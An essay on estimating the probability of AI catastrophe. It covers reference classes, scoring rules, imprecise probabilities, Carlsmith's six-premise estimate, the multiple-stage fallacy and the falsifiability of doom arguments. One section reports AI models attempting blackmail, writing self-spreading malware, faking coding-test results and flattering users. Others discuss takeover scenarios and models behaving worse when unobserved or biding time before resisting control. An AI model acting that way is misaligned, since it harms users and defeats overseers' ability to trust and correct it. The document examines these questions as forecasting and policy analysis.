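Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the record of similar drivers, who form the reference class that supplies the base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that there is never one correct class, and that the difficulty is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and he thinks such classes are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI extinction is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit would have been.

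Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem isn't peculiar to people who define probability as frequency. Anyone who bases a credence on evidence has to decide which features of the case matter, and different choices can lead to different credences. Here are three classes that someone could defend for AI:

| Reference class | Record | Base rate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Two dozen major technologies, from farming to the internet | None has wiped out humanity | 0% |
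| Mammal species that have shared the planet with people since 1500 | Roughly 80 of about 6,000 have died out | About 0.3% per century |
| Other human species alive when ours spread out of Africa | At least four, all of them gone | 100% |

A reference class is better when the process that produced its outcomes also operates in the new case. It should have enough members that one more would hardly change the rate, and nobody should have picked them for their outcomes. It is also better if dividing it by features that might matter leaves the rate about the same.

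The technologies are a poor match if the worry is about systems that pursue their own goals, because ploughs and steam engines had none. The list is also subject to a selection effect. If one of these technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be left to compile it, so anyone who does will find a rate of 0%. The mammals are a large class, and people caused many of the extinctions by hunting animals or taking their land, which resembles what some people fear from AI. But people design AI systems and can test them before release, whereas mammals had no such control over human beings. The rate also changes a great deal if we separate island species from the rest. The extinct humans fit best if AI would be a more capable rival. But there are only a handful of cases, archaeologists still dispute why they disappeared, and people think of them as an example because they died out.

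A forecaster can also combine the classes. Suppose they give the technologies a weight of 90%, the mammals 9% and the extinct humans 1%. The combined estimate for the century is

0.90 × 0% + 0.09 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.03%

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% weight on the extinct humans, which was not derived from a count of past cases but from a judgement about how closely advanced AI would resemble a rival species. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that past cases don't determine the number. The exercise is still useful because two people with different estimates can use it to identify what they should be arguing about.

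Alexander also argues that if we knew nothing about the future of AI, as some people say, our probability of catastrophe should be 50%. He says most people find that absurd because they know quite a lot, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He is right that we know these things, but knowing nothing would not imply a probability of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war could not give each a 50% chance of being what ends humanity, since the three would add up to 150%.

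A milder version of the same mistake produces estimates that are far too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend called Ed for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, and being 99% sure that nothing will happen seems overconfident to him, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

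### Can a theory supply the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to show what deriving a probability from a theory would involve. Before a stakeout, Holmes says the chance of catching his man is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the suspect is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and that everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. The nearest real case is an asteroid strike. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and what governments do about it. Some people have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right, we still wouldn't know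 whether anyone could control such an AI.

A calculation can be badly wrong even with plenty of data. titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls follow a curve called a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extension adds another seven. If the true curve bends down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower.

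Without a full theory, forecasters often divide the route to catastrophe into steps, such as someone building a powerful enough AI, its goals being wrong, and nobody noticing in time. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five steps a 20% chance, given the steps before, and another gives each 60%. Their totals are 0.03% and 7.8%, so a threefold disagreement about each step becomes a 243-fold disagreement about the outcome. Forecasters can also forget that the steps are connected. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual winner, a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each remaining stage. According to titotal, Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate who gets through the early ones has probably shown a strength that will help him later.

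Defenders of forecasting reply that useful forecasts seldom rest on a theory. No law of politics predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the probability of an invasion before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, then rose to 70% on 11 February. Some commentators were still denying in February that Russia would invade, which it did on the 24th. This is a single case, and people cite it because it came out well, but it shows that informal judgement can follow the evidence. Everyone could see within three months how the Metaculus forecasters had done, and forecasts of AI extinction lack such a check.

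### Can anyone show skill at it?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is so unlike the questions on which forecasters have built their records that those records give no reason to expect skill at predicting it. They would likewise not change their minds about aliens if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

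Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that practice on short-range questions teaches people to expect slow change, which could be a bad habit when forecasting over longer periods. A forecaster who always predicts no change can also seem skilled for a long time. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always rules it out has an 82% chance of a perfect record after ten years, but the disaster has a 64% chance of happening within fifty years.

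Short-range forecasting skill has become easier to prove. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a start-up founder's account of how his AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Seven months of winnings are no evidence that the system can forecast the rest of the century.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that we would have to score about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of beating G on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast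 and the outcome. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, we would need about a hundred million.

These enormous figures depend on F and G forecasting different events. Luck on the ordinary questions then swamps F's tiny advantage. If they forecast the same events, they give identical answers to 99% of the questions, and on those their luck cancels out. Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here. F's average advantage on the Brier score is ε³/3 per question, and the variance of that advantage is about ε⁴/3. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average must be about 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the number of questions is

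N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8/ε²

which is about 80,000. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 800 are enough.

So we could detect that someone exaggerates small risks if they and a better forecaster both answered several hundred questions about rare events. That test is demanding but possible, though it would not show that skill at forecasting rare floods or bankruptcies carries over to AI. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much harder to answer.

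They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster might prefer the high end of their range. But they admit in a note that the best strategy is to report the average of the range. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That may look inflated, but it is the correct number to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

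The wording of the question can affect the answer far more than the incentives do. titotal quotes a survey in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The researchers later asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. AI experts and practised forecasters also disagree widely, even after months of discussion.

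Any exact probability of AI catastrophe is therefore poorly supported, and a general defence of using probabilities doesn't change that. The same criticism applies to low estimates, including the claim that the risk is negligible, because nobody has better evidence for 0.01% than for 10%.

### What a government may do with the number

Better evidence would not by itself satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download limits the freedom of the people who would have used them. On this view, it isn't enough for the government to tell those people that an excellent panel of forecasters said 5%. The forecasters have to explain the figure in a way that the public can examine.

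One objection is that a government can't avoid using a probability by refusing to name one. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk, and suppose we value the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The restriction is then worthwhile if p is greater than

C / (f × L) = 1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1%

A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the restriction is acting as if the probability were below 1%.

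Inaction therefore needs a defence too, but the government may reject a restriction for reasons other than believing that p is below 1%. A court may acquit someone who is probably guilty, because a conviction requires stronger proof. A state could likewise refuse to impose large burdens on people without evidence they can inspect, whatever its officials privately believe about the risk.

Whether it should refuse is a question of political morality. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom. But the people an AI disaster would kill have not agreed to the risk, and a state that permits a dangerous activity may owe them an explanation too. When a company wants to run a new kind of reactor near a city, we don't usually let it go ahead just because the neighbours can't prove that the reactor is dangerous.

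Narayanan and Kapoor also make their own forecast, that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter asks how they can know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They could be right that restrictions increase the risk without knowing how large it is, but they would need evidence of the increase. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter replies that policies should also do good if the risk is high.

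### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster can give a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, instead of an exact figure. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. In its strict form, the forecaster's opinion consists of every probability that the evidence leaves open, with no best guess within the range.

Alexander thinks a single number is enough. He would give heads a 50% chance for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for some process he knows nothing about. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask. But new evidence changes these estimates by different amounts. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. For a coin whose bias could equally well have been anything, the chance is now about 92%. A government deciding whether to act or wait for more evidence needs to know how far that evidence could move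 the estimate.

A range conveys some of this, but it makes decisions harder. The restriction above was worthwhile if p was greater than 1%. A range of 0.1% to 10% spans that threshold, so it doesn't settle whether the restriction is worthwhile. The government could plan for the top of the range, but then it would become more cautious about a risk merely because it understood the risk less. If it planned for the middle, it would be using a single number again, and it would have to choose how to calculate that number. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while the geometric average, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equal steps, is 1%.

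In 2010, Adam Elga described another drawback of using a range of probabilities. Suppose there are two bets on the same uncertain claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if someone's probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet has a negative expected value at 80%, and the second has one at 10%. Many of the rules proposed for imprecise probabilities allow this person to turn down both bets if they are offered one after the other. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would plan ahead and consider the bets together.

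A government may not have to choose a point in the range if it can find policies that work well throughout. Planners call this robust decision making, and a commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset* recommends it as a better starting point than explicit probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies of this kind. For example, requiring companies to report serious accidents would probably be worth its modest cost whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. The method does not help with a measure such as a long ban on training larger models, which might be essential at 10% but wasteful at 0.1%.

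### Are predictions of doom unfalsifiable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the probability of catastrophe well above 10%. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky was already this pessimistic in 2022, when he announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that his research institute's new strategy was "death with dignity".

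Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in this, since critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of work that will destroy the world. They ask only that the theory make predictions about AI systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and they say it makes none. In their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, but have always declared new evidence compatible with their earlier beliefs.

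Strictly speaking, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a falsifiable prediction, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But this observation would come too late. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be left to learn from it, and if they are wrong, we can find out this way only by taking the risk. Their opponents have a similar problem if they predict only that developers will fix each fault in time, since a disaster would be the first clear sign that they were mistaken.

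Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely find it plotting to kill everyone, although they say the theory "would most naturally predict" such plotting. If they are right, the theory made a false prediction about current systems and is therefore falsifiable. This is consistent with their complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable only if Yudkowsky and Soares rescue it by changing it afterwards. That is an accusation about their conduct, which readers can check against what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before language models appeared.

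In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that truly wants to help and an AI with strange drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness would behave alike under ordinary conditions. We have to look at unusual conditions to tell them apart. An early version of Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and tried to write self-spreading malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its results on coding tests, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again. Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, even though they would say, if asked, that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "alien drives" predict such cases and that the theory "it's easy to make AIs nice" does not.

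Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and recognisably human. The forum writer S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, disagrees that all of them resemble human behaviour, citing several models' odd fascination with spirals. S.K. also points out that no AI known at the time could have survived without people or taken over the world. An AI with hostile goals would have had nothing to gain by attempting a takeover, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence that its goals were friendly.

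The bad cases support the theory only to the extent that they would be less likely if it were false. Suppose that failures like these were 95% likely if AIs have alien drives, and 80% likely if they only have correctable faults picked up from human writing and clumsy training. Seeing the failures multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who started at 10% should move to just under 12%. The failures are stronger evidence against the view that making AIs nice is easy, but Barnett and colleagues expect faults and think developers will correct them.

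Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour very little weight. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to a seemingly encouraging experiment by saying that a language model switches between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that chooses among them. They have a fair reason for treating good and bad behaviour differently. Companies train their models to be friendly, so we would expect friendliness on either theory, while blackmail appears in spite of the training. But this reason doesn't cover all their examples. Flattery may appear because users reward it, in which case the model is doing what it learned in training.

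### What the rival views predict before superintelligence

The two sides' arguments imply different answers to some questions that researchers could settle earlier:

| Development | If training changes only surface behaviour | If developers can correct AI step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train away one kind of misbehaviour | Related kinds keep appearing in situations the training did not cover | Related kinds become rarer too |
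| Models get better at recognising tests | They behave worse when they think nobody is checking | They behave much the same either way |
| Researchers learn to read a model's internal workings | They find goals unlike those the developers intended | They find goals close to those intended |
| AIs become able to resist control in some situations | They resist little until they could succeed | They cause small failures that developers notice and fix |

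The last row is the least useful test. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as hard to control as a large company such as Microsoft, so people can learn from their failures. A period without failures could mean either that the AIs were safe or that they were waiting for a better opportunity.

The other rows are fairer tests, although neither theory strictly entails the answers. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from current models may stop applying once AIs start to modify themselves or a new kind of AI replaces them. That may be true, but it weakens bad results as evidence for their theory as much as good results as evidence against it. If no earlier observation is evidence about what a superintelligence would do, their near-certainty rests entirely on theoretical arguments, such as their comparison of AI training to biological evolution. Critics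 can attack those arguments directly, as Barnett and colleagues do when they point out that evolution adjusts only a genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network.

### Where the critics stand now

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They contrasted this view with visions of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would limit how quickly AI has effects. But they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They are founding a research organisation, STABL,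 to study the question.

They also say they take recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research) seriously, because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on it. They plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on messier work.

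In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. These tests could supply some. If reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, forecasts of explosive progress will become more credible, and people whose arguments rely on slow progress in open-ended research will have to reconsider. The results would bear less directly on whether a more capable AI would be hostile, which is the main dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics.

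Kapoor and colleagues recommend many kinds of defence against AI risks, with society's resilience at the centre and alignment as only one part. We can see that resilience is worth having without a p(doom), but we still have to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on it. Better hospitals and more secure power grids would help after many kinds of AI accident but would do little against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Anyone who puts resilience first is therefore judging how likely that superintelligence is, even if they never put a number on it.

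## Faults that show before the outcome is known

A critic can find some faults in a forecast before the outcome is known. For example, the experts on the missile crisis gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Credences are coherent when together they obey the rules of probability, and the best-known argument for coherence is about betting.

### Bets that lose in every case

Suppose a forecaster called Maya gives a 60% chance that, by 2040, companies will sell AI that can do nearly any office job. If they do, she thinks there is a 20% chance that such an AI will escape its owner's control and do more than $1 trillion of damage, also by 2040. Asked separately for the chance that both things happen, she says 5%, because the story sounds unlikely.

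Her first two numbers imply 60% × 20%, or 12%, for both. Assume that she will buy or sell any ticket at the price her credences make fair, so that a ticket paying $100 on a 5% event costs $5. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets:

- Maya sells, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if companies sell the AI and the disaster follows.
- She buys, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster follows, with her money back if companies never sell such AI.
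- She buys, for $12, a ticket that pays $20 if companies sell the AI.

| What happens | Ticket she sold | Ticket with refund | Ticket on the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and disaster | −$95 | +$80 | +$8 | −$7 |
| AI, no disaster | +$5 | −$20 | +$8 | −$7 |
| No such AI | +$5 | $0 | −$12 | −$7 |

Each bet looks fair to Maya, yet together they cost her $7 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the rules of probability.

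Maya can refuse to bet, or accept any one of the bets but not all three. The usual reply is that the bets only expose a fault that was already there. Maya values the same prospect at $5 when asked directly and at $12 when she works it out from her other opinions, and the $7 is the difference. She would have the same problem deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster.

She could become coherent by raising the 5% to 12%, lowering the 20% to about 8%, or lowering the 60% to 25%, and the argument doesn't show which number is wrong. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.001% chance and someone who gives it 99% can both be coherent, as long as their other credences fit. So checking for coherence can prove that a forecaster has made a mistake, but passing the check is very weak evidence that they are right.

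### Six premises and a 5% risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of successive premises, as Maya should have done. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take control from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each credence below assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns show how the final answer changes if only that credence changes by ten percentage points.

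| Premise | Credence | Answer if 10 points lower | Answer if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
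| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The product of the six credences is 5.1%. Changing one credence by ten points changes the product by at most a quarter, and only the 40% premises have that much effect. But small disagreements in the same direction compound. Raising every credence by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, and lowering every credence by ten points gives 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

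He regarded the 5% as a lower bound because AI could take power even if one of his premises were false. A company might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without a strong incentive. He thought this might add a percentage point or two.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that this way of estimating tends to give answers that are far too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is Nate Silver's 2% estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the nomination. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier stages having happened and the listed route is the only one to the outcome, but people find it hard to estimate such conditional probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages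 happened rarely change their minds enough when they only imagine it.

The error can be large. Suppose a disaster needs six steps. If the world is badly prepared, each step has a 90% chance of following the one before, and if it is well prepared, each has a 20% chance. A forecaster thinks the two situations equally likely. Considered separately, every step has a 55% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 2.8%. The right answer is

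0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 26.6%

which is almost ten times higher. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is badly prepared, so the conditional probabilities should rise from 55% to 77%, 87%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

Those later figures will seem overconfident to anyone who has learned to distrust high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a real example from late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many people would have called those estimates reckless without the market price to support them.

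Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He points out that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%. Six premises at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares worries that the method produced it.

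Carlsmith tried to guard against this by also stating the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. If the low result came from the number of premises, the shorter version should have given a much higher answer. This is a weak defence, because he deliberately made the two versions agree and was used to thinking in six premises. Soares tried both versions on himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that he had made the mistake too.

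In reply, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to happen. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them deserves a very low probability, and listing its parts shows why. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts, that someone builds the AI and that everyone then loses to it. If a hidden factor links the stages, he would make it a premise of its own. He conceded one possible link, that a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be closer to losing control altogether than his 40% estimate allowed.

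Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% has little to do with the method. Soares's three credences were 85%, 95% and 95%, which are 1.3 times, 2.7 times and nearly five times Carlsmith's. The third is the credence that unsafe AIs, once in use, would defeat humanity, and here they disagree about how the world works. Soares thinks a warning disaster is unlikely because few AIs would be capable of causing a trillion-dollar disaster but not of killing everyone. He also thinks governments would waste any warning, as he believes they wasted Covid-19. Carlsmith points to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A critic can investigate these claims, and the decomposition is useful because it shows which ones matter most.

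By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. He explains why in a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had given a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would arrive, and 5% is about 8% of 65%. His numbers therefore implied that if he saw such machines arrive, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. Fairly soon after releasing the report, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. He found the fault by dividing one of his own numbers by another, without waiting for any outcome. But he didn't publish new credences for the six premises, so a critic can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

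### Counting too many routes

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that listing many ways an event could happen can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many stages it must pass through can lower it. Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each 5%, because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been under 10%.

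Routes also overlap. An AI starting a war and an AI releasing a virus may both depend on the same failure to control the AI. If all ten routes in the example always happened together, the total would be 5%, not 40%. Writers who stress the many ways AI could go wrong need to check that they haven't counted one cause several times.

The same inflation can affect arguments for optimism. Carlsmith restated his argument positively, saying that humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of his premises is false, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objects that this is the same calculation restated, so it doesn't check the original estimate. He suggests instead listing what survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%.

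That figure and Carlsmith's 5% can't both be right, because if survival has at most a 22.5% chance, catastrophe has at least a 77.5% chance. Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years if the technical problem turned out to be easy. That is a good reason to reject the 22.5%, but Soares makes the same criticism of long lists of stages. A forecaster who tries both lists and finds that the answers don't add up to 100% at least knows that one of the lists contains a mistake.

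### One survey, five headline figures

Forecasters who are unsure of each premise must also choose how to combine many uncertain estimates into one. Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that most people do this badly and so overestimate the danger. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone builds human-level AI and set no deadline. He then had a computer choose one person's answer at random for each premise, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the method to study why we see no alien civilisations.

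A low answer anywhere in the chain has a lasting effect. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a 100% for the last premise can't bring the total back up. More than half of Bates's simulated results were therefore below 3%, although around 5% of them put the risk at 50% or more. His headline figure was 1.6%, but the same survey supports several others:

| Method | Risk of catastrophe |
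|---|---|
| Ask people for the overall risk and combine their answers | 23.2% |
| Combine the answers on each premise, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the ordinary average of the simulated results | About 10% |
| Take their median, the middle result | Just under 3% |
| Take the geometric mean of their odds | 1.6% |

(Bates loosely puts the ordinary average at "perhaps around 15%", but readers who worked from his results got 9.7%.)

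The last three differ if, for example, the risk is 0.01%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50% in five equally likely worlds. The ordinary average is then 12.8%, the median is 3% and the geometric mean is 2%. To calculate the geometric mean, we turn each risk into odds (a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9), multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability. If the lowest risk were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.8%, while the ordinary average would hardly change.

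The objection to Bates's choice is that only the ordinary average matches how often the disaster would happen. If someone picked one of those five worlds at random 1,000 times and let events run each time, we should expect 128 disasters, not 20. In Bates's own results, 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, so those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. A forecaster who believed Bates's distribution but bet at 1.6% would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

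There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, because it gives equal weight to confidence that the event will happen and confidence that it won't. But each of Bates's simulated results mixes survey answers from up to six people, and any one of them may not have believed the total. Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between them. If people who expect unsafe AI to be common also expect it to be hard to stop, keeping each person's answers together would raise the ordinary average. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to such correlations.

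He has a better case when he says that a single figure leaves out information that matters for planning. A government that knew the risk was 50% might give up much of AI's economic benefit to reduce it, while one that knew it was 0.1% might only prepare for emergencies. Research that could show which situation we are in could therefore be very valuable, and an average of 10% doesn't show that. But a government that has to act before the research is done should still use the ordinary average.

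### Which way a credence can move

Carlsmith's realisation about the 92% relied on a rule that connects what people believe now with what they expect to believe later. A coherent forecaster who expects to handle new evidence sensibly must have a credence equal to the average of the credences they might have after seeing it, weighted by how likely each is. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be alarmingly clever. They would put catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence today should be

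0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10% today but expects, on average, to be more worried later. The forecaster already has a reason for the higher estimate and should raise it now.

The rule doesn't stop anyone from predicting the direction of the next change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them more confident. The likely rise is one percentage point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the two balance when weighted by their probabilities. Carlsmith gives a similar example, which he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile down the river. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will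 then rise to 10%. Similarly, a person who thinks that AI will probably arrive and probably be safe may reasonably expect to grow a little more worried for a while.

The rule limits how likely people can think it is that they will become much more worried. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Otherwise those cases alone would push the average of their possible future credences above today's figure, since no credence can fall below zero to compensate. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once gave a figure of one in five million, which allows at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The same limits apply to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99%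 sure of doom can think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

A critic can ask forecasters how likely they are to see evidence that would change their estimate, and what the new estimate would be. Suppose a sceptic says the risk is below one in 1,000 because no leading scientific journal has published the argument. If they think there is a 10% chance that one will, and would then put the risk above 1%, their present estimate must already be above one in 1,000, since 10% of 1% is one in 1,000.

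The sceptic doesn't have to raise their estimate now if they don't trust their future reactions. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a fear of flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on board but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his later self more about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. The rule also doesn't require anyone to defend an old estimate. A forecaster who finds a mistake in their reasoning should change their estimate, even if they had thought such a change very unlikely.

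### How much a credence should move

A critic who can't see a forecaster's expectations can still examine the record of their forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that a rational forecaster's credence should move, on average, exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. They measure movement by squaring each change in the credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a change from p₁ to p₂, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

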